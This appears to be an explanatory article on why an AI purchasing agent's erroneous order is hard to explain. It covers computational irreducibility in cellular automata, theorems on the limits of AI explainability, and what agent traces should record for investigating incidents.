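# Investigating unexpected AI agent behaviour when computational irreducibility blocks a simple explanation

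## Heuristic agents, anomalies and computational irreducibility

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that pursues a task by choosing actions and using tools over many steps. An anomaly is an outcome that the agent's operator did not expect, given the task and the agent's earlier behaviour. Investigating an anomaly means working out afterwards what happened and what to change, but some systems are so complex that there may be no short, accurate explanation. Computational irreducibility, an idea from the theory of computation that is narrower than it sounds, affects how much of an explanation anyone can hope for.

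In an invented example, a hospital's maintenance department needs 40 air filters and gives the job to a purchasing agent. The agent searches catalogues, compares prices and fills in forms over 60 steps. Each step consists of one response from the model, the action it triggers and the result. The whole sequence, from first input to last action, is one run. At the end, the supplier confirms an order for 4,000 filters. The record shows two mistakes. At step 14, the agent read a catalogue page listing the filters in packs of 100 but noted the pack size as 1, so it ordered 40 packs instead of 40 filters. At step 31, its instructions called for a comparison with the department's past orders, but it skipped the comparison and moved on to the delivery address.

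### How the agent works

The agent is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every fragment of text that might come next. Software draws one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the response is complete. If the response contains a request in an agreed format, such as to open a page or submit a form, the software carries it out through a tool and adds the result to the text. This growing text, called the context, contains the instructions and the earlier reasoning and results. Unless the operator has added another store, the context is the model's only memory of the run. The wrong pack size from step 14 was therefore part of the input at step 31, and nothing distinguished it from the correct facts around it.

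The random draw also affects what the agent does. Repeated runs will nearly always agree when one continuation is far more probable than the rest, but when two are close in probability, a single draw can change the rest of the run. A second run on the same request might well have ordered 40.

This agent learned to read pack sizes through training, which adjusted billions of numbers until the model's outputs scored well on a huge body of examples. No engineer wrote the rule it uses. It behaves like a collection of learned rules of thumb, perhaps including one that a price this low belongs to a single item. A heuristic agent is one that relies on many such rules rather than on one explicit algorithm. A conventional ordering program would divide 40 by the pack size and round up, and anyone could check the line of code that does it. The heuristic agent has no such line to check, although it can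 handle catalogue pages that no programmer foresaw. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a blog post about teaching theoretical computer science, draws the same contrast: people knew how most well-designed programs worked, or at least how they were supposed to work, but with neural networks they can mostly only observe the inputs and outputs.

### What "why did it do that?" asks for

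The maintenance manager, who has 4,000 filters on the way, may want to know a cause. Here, a cause is something in the run that would have led to an order for 40 if it had gone differently. The misread pack size is one cause. The skipped check is another if the comparison would have stopped the order.

The manager may instead want a reason, meaning the consideration that favoured the action. The request was for 40 filters and the agent's notes gave one filter per pack, so ordering 40 packs was sensible, but this does not explain the misreading. A prediction would answer a different question, whether the agent will do this next week with gloves or light bulbs. The finance office may only want to know who is answerable, which could be the agent's developer, the supplier with the confusing page, or whoever let a program place orders of that size without approval.

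Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. An investigator who knows that one order in 200 goes wrong in this way can predict the year's losses without knowing the cause, and finding out why this order went wrong doesn't show how often to expect the same error. Irreducibility is primarily a claim about prediction, and it is easiest to see in a system far simpler than any agent.

### Simple rules, with and without a shortcut

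An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), that changes in discrete steps. A cell's new colour depends on its own old colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so a rule lists eight new colours, one for each way, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each rule's number is its list of 1s and 0s read as a binary number.

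| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 158 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If row 0 is a single black cell on a white background, row n is at most 2n + 1 cells wide. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) estimate that filling in every row through row n takes about n² cell updates. Reaching row 1,000 therefore takes roughly a million updates.

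Rule 158 doesn't require that work. Every even row after row 0 consists of repeated blocks of 1110 followed by a single 1, and every odd row is 111 followed by repeats of 0011. Row 1,000 is therefore 1110 written five hundred times, followed by a 1. Rule 90, which makes a cell black exactly when its two neighbours differ, produces a more elaborate nested pattern of triangles but still has a shortcut. If n is a power of two, only the two end cells of row n are black, and black and white cells alternate in the row just before it. In general, if the cells of row n are numbered from the left edge, starting at 0, the odd-numbered cells are white, and cell 2k is black exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has one. For both rules, the effort of finding row n grows in proportion to n, as the row's length does, instead of n².

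Rule 30 differs from Rule 158 only in the table's entry for three black cells. Its first rows after the starting cell are 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001, and nobody has found a formula for the ones that follow. Some regular stripes appear on the left of the pattern, but the column down the middle looks like a record of fair coin tosses. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer who discovered the rule's behaviour, reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) that 500,025,038 of the column's first billion cells are black and that they show no repeating cycle. He also ran statistical tests of randomness on the column, which found no significant regularity, and tried a neural network, without success.

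### Wolfram's idea and a definition of it

Wolfram had included small pictures of Rule 30 in scientific papers before paying them much attention. In Pioneer Works' *Picture This*, he recalls that he could no longer ignore the complexity after seeing a large, high-resolution printout in June 1984. Generalising from this in a 1985 paper and then in the book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he conjectured that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their state after n steps is to go through all n steps. Scientists had tended to assume that the right model would let them predict a system with far less work than the system itself goes through, as astronomers do with the orbits of planets. Wolfram has since applied his conclusion to machine learning.

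*Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) points out that the book gave no exact formal definition. Zwirn and Delahaye had by then supplied one. On their definition, a process is irreducible if every program that can compute the nth state, for all n, produces along the way and in order a series of intermediate results from which one fixed decoder quickly recovers states 1, 2, 3 and so on. "Quickly" means in a time that becomes negligible beside the average time for one step of the simulation. The definition allows intermediate results that are near-copies of the states because requiring the exact states would be too strict. A program could then escape the definition by computing a slightly scrambled copy of each state in turn and unscrambling only the last, even though this saves no work.

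It follows that no program can compute the states of an irreducible process faster than the best step-by-step simulator, except by a constant factor of the kind a better computer would give. This is because running the decoder each time the program produces an intermediate result turns the program into a step-by-step simulator, while adding almost nothing to its running time.

Irreducibility is a property of a whole sequence of states, never of a single state, because the same program has to work for every n. A trivially fast program can produce any single state by storing the answer and printing it. Zwirn and Delahaye tried and abandoned definitions based on how complex each state is or how much computation is needed to produce it. A process whose states are only ever 0 or 1 might be irreducible, even though neither state is complex.

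It makes sense to ask whether the purchasing agent's behaviour is computationally reducible only for a family of cases, such as what the agent would do with every possible request, or how a run would continue over any number of steps. "Order 4,000 filters" is one output of one finished run, so taken alone it is neither reducible nor irreducible.

### Whether anyone has proved it

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is computationally irreducible. Wolfram strongly suspects it is, but says that his suspicion is not a proof. In 2019 he offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether black and white cells are equally frequent in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n units of work. All three questions were still open as of October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the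 website of an amateur project working on the first.

Two papers have made limited progress. In *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, Condrey (2026) proved that no column can settle permanently into a single colour if the starting row has a finite, non-zero number of black cells. The proof does not rule out longer repeating cycles. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) contains a result more relevant to shortcuts. In Rule 150, which is Rule 30 with one term left out of its formula, the nth entry of the column beside the centre depends only on whether the binary form of n ends in an even or an odd number of zeros. A machine with a handful of internal states can work that out by reading the digits of n from the right. For the centre column of Rule 30, a machine of this type would need at least 8,191 states, which rules out a small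 shortcut of this kind but not of other kinds.

Even a full answer to the third prize question could leave irreducibility unsettled, because the question concerns one cell per row and Zwirn and Delahaye's definition concerns the whole row. If computing the nth centre cell provably takes at least n units of work, there might still be a way to write out all of row n in about n units, as there is for Rule 90, and Rule 30 would then be reducible.

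Rule 110 is more confusing because some authors do call its irreducibility proven. The rule is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, infer from this that it is irreducible, and describe it as the only elementary rule known to be so. But they use "irreducible" more loosely. Universality, as Wolfram notes, means that some starting rows reproduce a given computation, and it does not settle how long a result takes to compute from one particular starting row. Under the stricter definition, Rule 110's irreducibility is still unproven, and *Explaining Emergence* (2023) lists it among the cases that remain to be rigorously demonstrated. Krumm and Müller also question the definition itself, because it involves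 so many choices of detail that nobody can say how many functions satisfy it.

Proofs of this type are hard to find because they must rule out every possible program, including those nobody has thought of. Most known lower bounds are weak, showing only that a program must at least read its input. Assumptions that no shortcut exists can also be wrong. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered how to find the nth binary digit of π without computing the earlier ones, which people had assumed was impossible. His method still takes at least on the order of n units of work, so it doesn't save much time. For Rule 30, it is therefore accurate to say only that no shortcut is known, which is a weaker claim than that none exists.

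### Speed, length and intelligibility

Computational irreducibility, which concerns the time needed to compute a result, is often confused with incompressibility, which concerns the length of a description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. "01" repeated a thousand times has low complexity because a short program can print it. A string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. Most strings are incompressible, since a simple counting argument shows that fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

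Compressibility and computational reducibility are different properties. The first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column are highly compressible, because a program of a few lines can print them all from the rule, the single black starting cell and the number of rows. But nobody knows how to make that program skip ahead to a later cell. A long table of coin tosses has no description much shorter than the table itself, yet finding the nth toss takes a single lookup.

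The confusion appears in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025), which states that when a system is irreducible, the complexity of its history, given the starting state, grows in proportion to the number of steps. This cannot be right for a system that follows a fixed rule, because the rule, the starting state and the step count are enough to reproduce the history. Of these, only the step count grows, by about one binary digit each time the number of steps doubles.

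Neither speed nor length determines whether a person can follow an account. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture, produced together with the company's model Claude. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every inference, and that it has passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages and was unreadable. Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asks whether anyone will ever understand the proof. Every step is open to inspection and none is in doubt. A readable proof may still exist, since nobody has shown otherwise.

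Nobody has proved that running the purchasing agent is the fastest way to predict it. A proof seems unlikely soon for a program with billions of adjustable numbers, since the question is still open even for Rule 30. A description that would reproduce the run exactly is long, because it has to include all those numbers and some record of the random draws. But anyone in the maintenance department can follow the explanation "it took a pack of 100 for a single filter, and then skipped the comparison with past orders." If correcting the pack size at step 14 would have resulted in 40 filters, that explanation gives the manager a cause, whether or not there is a faster way to predict the agent.

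## What the limits on explanation rule out and what they leave possible

The explanation of the 4,000 filters fits in one sentence. Several recent arguments, some with proofs, seem to rule out explanations that short for anything as complicated as a language model. Where these arguments hold, they limit only a complete account of what a system would do on every input, which the maintenance manager never asked for.

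### Wolfram on what training finds

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applied his idea to trained systems, using experiments small enough to draw. He replaced the neural network with a grid of cells like those of a cellular automaton, except that each position can follow its own rule. In one experiment, every position used either Rule 4 or Rule 146, and the goal was a pattern that grows from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. Each training step switched the rule at one random position and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

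This crude procedure reached the goal easily. Different sequences of random switches led to different grids, most with no recognisable mechanism. A person can meet the same goal by putting one cell of the second rule in the right place, but the training procedure normally finds a tangled solution instead. After 50,000 changes, grids built from two elementary logical operations also came to approximate a simple numerical function, and again the pictures showed no recognisable method.

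Wolfram concludes that training finds some complicated process, typically an irreducible one, that happens to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism. He compares this to making a wall from whatever stones were lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those were the stones. An investigator can still trace every computational step of the trained system, but Wolfram tells people not to expect a "global human-level explanation" of what it does.

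Wolfram argues that any irreducible system still contains pockets of reducibility, meaning aspects of its behaviour that do have a shortcut. For example, a gas as a whole flows according to simple laws, even though the paths of its individual molecules are extremely complicated. Large machine-learning systems also show some regularities in aggregate, such as smooth curves of improvement during training. Wolfram leaves open whether the pockets in these systems coincide with anything that people want to know.

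The experiments support part of this. They show that a search that rewards only results can settle on a needlessly complicated solution when a simple one exists, which is a good reason not to expect simple rules inside an agent. But they don't show that the processes are irreducible. Wolfram writes of processes that "we can expect to be computationally irreducible", and a complicated pattern doesn't prove it. Rule 30 produces one, and whether Rule 30 is irreducible is still unsettled. The definition also doesn't apply to a single 50-step pattern. The experiment closest to a language model used a miniature one that learned to continue a sine wave.

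### The Complexity Gap Theorem

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves one limit on explanation. Rao treats an AI system as a function f, which assigns an output to every possible input. An explanation is another function, g, with the same sets of possible inputs and outputs, that approximates f and is simple enough for people to understand. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), which is the length of the shortest program that computes g.

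The theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, f(x) and g(x) differ for at least one input x.

Suppose g is simpler than f but the two agree on every input. Then they are the same function, so the shortest program for g also computes f. This means K(f) is at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler. (The argument doesn't need the constant, as long as the same machine runs both programs.) A perfectly accurate explanation of a system, in this sense, is therefore as complex as the system itself.

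The proof doesn't identify the input x or show that there is more than one such input. The theorem holds whether a short rule for the purchasing agent fails only on a catalogue page in a language that no supplier uses or fails every Tuesday. It also doesn't limit how wrong g is at x.

Rao's result about larger errors concerns functions with no pattern. If a function gives a random yes or no for every string of n bits, a full table of its answers has 2ⁿ entries. Rao states that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs, but the counting in the proof supports this only for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length. That is still a severe limit, but an agent that does useful work is not like a random table. Its purchases follow from requests, prices and pack sizes often enough for a hospital to rely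 on it.

The theorem also doesn't apply to the explanation the manager received, "It took a pack of 100 for a single filter", because that explanation doesn't assign an output to every input, as Rao's do. A short function can easily match the agent on the one request that went wrong. For example, a program that always prints "order 40 packs" matches it, but is useless because it doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had read the page correctly. An explanation of an incident has to be right about the run itself and about a few altered versions of it.

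Rao's treatment of local explanations comes closer to this. A local explanation only has to match the system in a neighbourhood of one input. For any given length, the best explanation of a neighbourhood is at least as accurate as the best explanation of the whole, because the neighbourhood is part of the whole. Rao also claims that local explanations can be extremely short for smooth functions, where small changes in the input make only small changes in the output. This is true if the neighbourhood is so small that a single value describes the output well. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the area into cells and gives each a value, but doesn't count the space needed to store those values. An agent isn't smooth anyway, since one wrong number in its notes can change the whole order. A particular incident may therefore have a short local explanation, but nothing guarantees it.

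### A bound on fully faithful explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the system's performance to the picture. They argue that four things can't all hold at once: the environment is complex, the AI performs well in it, the explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is short enough for a person to understand. Their result also covers systems that draw their outputs at random, as language models do. If all lengths are in bits, the inequality is:

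E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X, Y | An input and its correct output, drawn from the environment in which the AI works |
| E | The average over such pairs |
| Q(Y\|X) | The probability that the AI gives output Y when it receives input X |
| −log Q(Y\|X) | The log perplexity, which is 0 if the AI is certain to give the correct output and grows as that output becomes less likely |
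| ℓ | The length of a completely faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on input X |
| C(Y\|X) | The length of the shortest program that prints Y when given X |
| c | A constant that is the same for every AI and every input |

An explanation is "completely faithful" here only if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision.

The inequality holds because a faithful explanation can serve as part of a program. Anyone who can calculate the AI's output probabilities can design a code that gives likely outputs short code words, with about −log Q(Y|X) bits for output Y. The explanation and the code word together are enough to reconstruct Y, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest program that prints Y, apart from small bookkeeping terms. If the correct outputs are complex and the AI gives them high probability, the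 explanation therefore has to be long.

How long an explanation must be depends on C(Y|X), which can't exceed the length of the output by more than a constant, because a program can always contain the output word for word and print it. If an agent produces a 2,000-character confirmation, the complexity of that text is at most about 14,000 bits, at 7 bits per character. Constants aside, the inequality can't require an explanation longer than about 2,000 characters, or roughly a page. The real requirement will be lower, because ordinary text is compressible and the log perplexity counts towards the total. For the quantity field on the purchasing agent's order form, which holds a few digits, the bound is trivial.

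Suzuki and Wang show why length matters by comparing the size of a small language model with how much a person can read. The model has 7 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 28 billion bits at 4 bits each. Someone reading day and night at normal speed would read about 4 billion bits in a year, so the file would take seven years. The file is a completely faithful explanation that nobody can use. But the inequality, applied to one output at a time, doesn't show that a faithful explanation has to be anywhere near that size.

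Ordinary randomness doesn't strengthen the bound either. If many different outputs are acceptable and the environment picks among them by chance, the complexity of the outputs rises, but the log perplexity rises by about as much, so the two cancel. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that if entropy, the usual measure of average unpredictability, replaces complexity in the inequality, the inequality implies nothing about the length of explanations. Only fixed detail that nobody can work out from the input strengthens the bound. Their example is an environment with one possible input and one correct output, a long incompressible string. There is no randomness, so a perfect AI has a log perplexity of zero, and a faithful explanation of it must be about as long as the string.

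A model that has memorised thousands of part numbers is a similar case. If a long list of questions were treated as a single input and their answers as a single output, the inequality would give a much higher bound for any explanation that has to cover them all. The result therefore strongly limits a complete account of everything a model has learned, but it does very little to limit an account of one order, such as the one where the purchasing agent misread a pack size printed on the page it was given.

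Suzuki and Wang consider only completely faithful explanations and leave partly faithful ones to future work. They still advise people to explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

The most sweeping claim comes from Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. Cheng argues by contradiction. If someone could fully explain a large language model (LLM), a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. These rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. But forty years of experience show that expert systems are weaker than LLMs, so the rules can't cover everything the LLM does, which contradicts the assumption. Cheng concludes that whatever makes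 LLMs more valuable than expert systems is the part that readable rules can't capture.

Cheng's argument uses "expert system" in two senses. The expert systems that proved weak were the ones people managed to write, mostly by interviewing specialists. A rule set that described an LLM completely would, by assumption, do everything the LLM does. Nobody has ever built such a system, and the failures of the 1980s are no evidence about how well it would work. To rule it out, Cheng would need a limit on how many rules people can read. The argument would then be close to Rao's theorem that a short rule set must go wrong somewhere, but it wouldn't follow that the errors fall in the valuable part of what the LLM does.

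Even if no rule set covers all of an LLM's abilities, rules may still cover some valuable ones. The pack-size calculation, for example, is quite valuable to a maintenance department and takes one line of code. Cheng's conclusion would require that rules cover no valuable ability, but the contradiction shows at most that they fail to cover some ability.

Cheng has a separate argument that doesn't depend on history. A skilled butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, can't put his technique into words. Cheng argues that this is because the angle of the wrist, the force and the position of the blade all depend continuously on one another, which no list of discrete rules can capture. That may be true of butchers, but an LLM runs on digital hardware, where every number has finitely many digits and every operation is a discrete rule. The difficulty in writing an LLM out as rules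 is the number of rules. Wolfram also found that a small neural network kept working after he rounded its numbers to a limited set of levels.

Cheng also argues that an AI system couldn't supply the explanation, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents an LLM from fully describing itself, and any larger system that explained it would need explaining too. But Gödel's theorem limits which statements of arithmetic a formal system can prove. It doesn't stop a program from describing itself, and programmers have long written programs that print their own complete source code. Nor does the larger system need explaining if people can check its explanation without trusting it. If a second model suggests that the purchasing agent misread the pack size, the investigator can check the catalogue page.

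There is still considerable historical evidence that explanation has limits. Specialists and programmers spent years trying to write down what specialists know, and the results worked only in narrow fields. Anyone who hopes to replace a heuristic agent with a readable list of its rules should expect the same difficulty. Cheng also sees value in "local causal understanding", and investigating one incident requires little more than that.

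### Predicting a coarser description

Wolfram's pockets of reducibility are more useful when there is a method for finding them, and one exists for cellular automata. The method is coarse-graining, which means describing a system by fewer, larger-scale variables and dropping the remaining detail. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld look for a simpler rule that can replace a complicated one while keeping track of less.

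They first group the cells of a row into blocks of equal size, say three cells, and work out how the original rule changes each block over three steps. Next they choose a projection, which assigns a label to every possible block and discards information by giving some blocks the same label. They then check whether the current labels alone determine the next ones. If two rows have the same labels now but different labels after the next update, they try another block size or projection. If the check succeeds for every possible row, the labels follow their own rule, and running the original automaton and then labelling the result gives the same answer as labelling the starting row and running the new rule.

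Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and labelled a block black if all three cells were black, and white otherwise. The labels follow Rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Large black regions therefore shrink steadily from the edges, and anyone can predict when they will vanish, even though there is no known shortcut for predicting the finer pattern around them.

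The method worked for 240 of the 256 elementary rules but failed for the other 16, including Rule 30. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they ran out of computing power and that larger blocks would succeed, because they argue that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale.

Rule 110 has two very different kinds of description. In one, blocks of cells share a label when the difference between them doesn't affect anything later. With blocks of six cells, two of the 64 possible blocks could share a label, which left 63 labels. Larger blocks allowed more merging. With blocks of 12, 1,131 of the 4,096 labels could be removed, or about 28 per cent. None of the detail lost in this way affected the long-term behaviour. But the simplified automaton's behaviour is just as complex as the original's, so having fewer labels doesn't make Rule 110 predictable.

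The other description does make Rule 110 predictable. Rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010, which can only occur in the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld labelled each block of five cells 1 if it was 01010 and 0 otherwise. After one update, every label is 0 and stays 0. We can therefore predict with complete reliability that this pattern won't come back, even though Rule 110 can carry out any computation, but the labels leave out everything else about the automaton.

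Much of the lost detail was relevant. In Rule 146, changing one cell inside a block can leave the block's label unchanged but still cause differences that spread without limit through the finer pattern. Those differences never appear in the labels, so the coarse description remains correct. It is a good description only if the labels record what somebody wants to know.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's shorter paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, contains an artificial example closer to an agent. Each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128, and neither affects the other. The whole system is as hard to predict as Rule 110, but someone who cares only about the digits can ignore the letters.

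The purchasing agent may be partly like this. The wording of its reasoning varies unpredictably from run to run, while the order might depend only on the quantity requested and the pack size in its notes. If so, those two numbers are a useful coarse description. An investigator can test it much as Israeli and Goldenfeld tested theirs, by checking whether runs with the same two numbers produce the same order. The check can cover only a sample of the agent's runs, and a few exceptions might be tolerable. If many runs with the same two numbers produce different orders, the description is missing something that affects the order.

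### Whether deployed agents are irreducible

These limits would matter less if agents weren't irreducible, and nobody has shown that they are. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* comes closest to a proof. It defines an autonomous agent as one that keeps internal states, generates actions partly from its own logic, and can read from and write to its environment. It argues that such an agent, if it can pursue arbitrary goals, can imitate any computer by using the environment as memory. The agent could therefore run Rule 110, which the paper counts as irreducible.

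This shows at most that the agent can carry out an irreducible computation, not that it does so when it buys filters. A laptop can also run Rule 110, but that doesn't make it any less predictable when it adds up a column of figures. The proof also assumes unlimited resources, which the paper lists as a limitation. And the paper denies that AI systems can have genuine autonomy at all, so by its own account the theorem doesn't apply to them.

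A related theorem in the same paper concerns undecidability. No single procedure can tell, for every possible starting point, whether an autonomous agent will ever reach a given state. This holds only when the number of steps is unlimited. If the operator stops every run after 60 steps, they can always find out by running the agent for 60 steps and checking whether it reached the state.

No one has proved the opposite either, that a deployed agent has a general shortcut. An investigator can still safely assume there is none, because irreducibility is much less of an obstacle after a run than before it.

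### Investigating a run that has finished

Irreducibility would be a serious problem for a manager who wants a guarantee before the purchasing agent starts. An investigator arrives after the agent has taken all 60 steps and, with a good record of them, has nothing left to predict. Replaying the run repeats the same steps, so it takes no more computation than the original run did.

Testing a proposed cause is also practical. To test whether the misread pack size produced the order for 4,000 filters, the investigator corrects the note at step 14 and lets the agent continue from there. Irreducibility would mean that none of the remaining 46 steps can be skipped, but running 46 steps is still practical. Because the agent's responses involve random draws, a single altered run is weak evidence, so the investigator compares several runs from step 14 with the corrected note and several with the wrong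 one. If the huge order appears in nearly all the runs with the wrong note and almost none with the corrected note, the explanation has passed a test that doesn't require knowing how the model works inside.

Finding a cause without any idea of where to look is much harder. Suppose each of the 60 steps could plausibly have gone in ten other ways, and each alternative needs 20 runs to average out the random draws. Testing them all would take 12,000 runs. Some outcomes need two things to go wrong together, and testing every pair of changes at different steps would take about 3.5 million runs. If investigators had a fast way to predict the effect of a change, they could screen these possibilities without running them all. Without one, they have to pick a few candidates from the transcript, and they may miss a cause that leaves no sign there.

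Investigators can describe an agent's behaviour in aggregate without explaining any individual run. If the agent handles 1,000 typical requests and over-orders on five of them, the long-run rate is probably between 2 and 12 in 1,000. The calculation is the same whether or not the agent is computationally irreducible. It does assume that future requests will resemble those in the sample, so a new supplier with an unfamiliar page layout could make the estimate useless.

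After confirming the cause of one bad order, an investigator will usually want a broader rule, such as that the agent misreads pack sizes on this supplier's pages. By the Complexity Gap Theorem, any simple rule for everything the agent does will have exceptions. A rule about one supplier covers far fewer inputs and might have no exceptions, but the investigator can find out only by running the agent on more of that supplier's pages.

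## What to record before anything goes wrong

To restart the purchasing agent from step 14 with the correct pack size, investigators need a copy of everything in its context at that step. If nobody saved one, that context may be impossible to recover.

If a conventional ordering program ordered 40 packs, it must have used a pack size of 1, so an investigator can find the error from the order without any log. That isn't possible with the agent, which might have ordered 40 packs because it misread the catalogue or because it confused packs with filters. The only known way to find an intermediate state is to run the agent again from the start, but a second run will have different random draws and perhaps a different catalogue page.

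Working backwards can fail even without randomness. Under Rule 128, which shrinks black regions from their edges, any row without three black cells side by side turns completely white, so nobody can tell from the white row which of those rows came before it. This loss doesn't depend on irreducibility, since Rule 128 is easy to predict. When a system is irreducible, there is also no quick way to recompute a lost later state from the starting state.

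### What a trace must hold

The transcript of a run is the readable text of its messages, reasoning, actions and tool results. A trace is the full record, which also includes the inputs, settings, versions and timing. Investigators can use each item in a trace to answer a different question.

| Item | Question it answers | In the filter order |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts and context at every step | What text was the model working from? | Was the catalogue page still in the context at step 31? |
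| Model and tool versions | Is today's agent the same as the one that ran? | Did an update change how the agent reads tables? |
| Sampling settings and seeds | How much room was there for chance? | Could another draw have given a pack size of 100? |
| Every tool call and result | What did the agent do, and what came back? | Did the order form receive 40 or 4,000? |
| Memory reads and writes | Did a fact come from this run or an earlier one? | Had an earlier run stored the wrong pack size? |
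| Messages between agents | Where did an error enter, and who passed it on? | Did a budgeting agent approve the total? |
| Permissions | What could the agent do, and who allowed it? | Who let it place orders of this size? |
| Scheduling order | Which of several overlapping events came first? | Did the approval arrive before the order or after it? |
| State of outside systems | What was true outside the agent at the time? | What did the supplier's page show that morning? |

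The recorded context has to be the exact text that went into the model, because many agents shorten or summarise their context when it grows too long. If the software had cut the catalogue page before step 31, the agent could no longer have checked its note against the page, and a log of the original messages wouldn't show that the page was missing.

Sampling settings, such as temperature, control the random draw. A lower temperature makes the draw favour probable fragments more strongly. A seed is a number that starts the random-number generator. Reusing a seed makes the same response more likely but does not guarantee it, so the trace should include the response as well as the settings.

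When several agents or tools work at the same time, the order in which they act matters. Clocks on different machines can disagree by more than the gap between two events, so timestamps alone may put the events in the wrong order. If every event passes through one program, that program can avoid the problem by numbering each one.

Outside systems are the hardest to record. The hospital can't copy the supplier's database, but it can save each page exactly as the agent received it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent at its boundaries, meaning the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or decides what to do next. The tool saves the input and output at each boundary, along with details such as the model version. This is enough when the output depends only on the recorded input, but not when a tool also uses something hidden, such as a clock or a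 stock database. The recorder also misses any boundary the developer forgot to mark.

### How much the inputs help

Many logs contain only what the agents wrote. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this omission impairs failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, consists of 220 failures from 380 recorded runs. Captain-Agent, which assembles a team of agents for each task, produced 85 of the failures; Magentic-One, whose agents have fixed roles, produced 91; and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, produced 44.

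A small program between the agents and the model copied every request and response, so the researchers didn't have to modify the agents. Each trace also includes the task, the agents' configuration, and the system's design and code. Experts independently marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, then discussed uncertain cases to settle them. Before that discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

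The decisive step is the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later step was meant to catch an earlier mistake and didn't, the later step counts as decisive. The decisive step in the filter order is therefore probably the skipped comparison at step 31 rather than the misreading at step 14.

Chen and colleagues gave an automated investigator the traces and the correct answer to the failed task. The investigator was itself an agent that could browse the traces and look up details. The researchers then removed parts of the record and measured how often the investigator still agreed with the experts.

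| What the investigator could read | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Inputs and outputs, no metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and metadata, no inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Adding inputs to a trace that already had outputs and metadata raised step-level accuracy from 19 to 30 per cent and agent-level accuracy from 56 to 66 per cent. The paper's headline gains of 76 per cent for steps and 22 per cent for agents are larger because they are relative and compare the full trace with outputs alone. They equal about 13 and 12 percentage points.

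Even with the full trace, the investigator identified the correct step only about 30 per cent of the time. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step raised accuracy to just 33 per cent, while withholding the correct answer lowered it from 30 to 26 per cent. The models compared included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better, but no model can read an input that wasn't saved. Chen and colleagues also examined 184 failures in Who&When, an earlier benchmark that keeps only outputs, and judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of them.

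### Trace formats

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity, publishes the main shared format for these records. The format's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a list of named fields. Each model call or tool call produces one span. Spans can contain other spans, so an investigator can see which tool calls belonged to which run.

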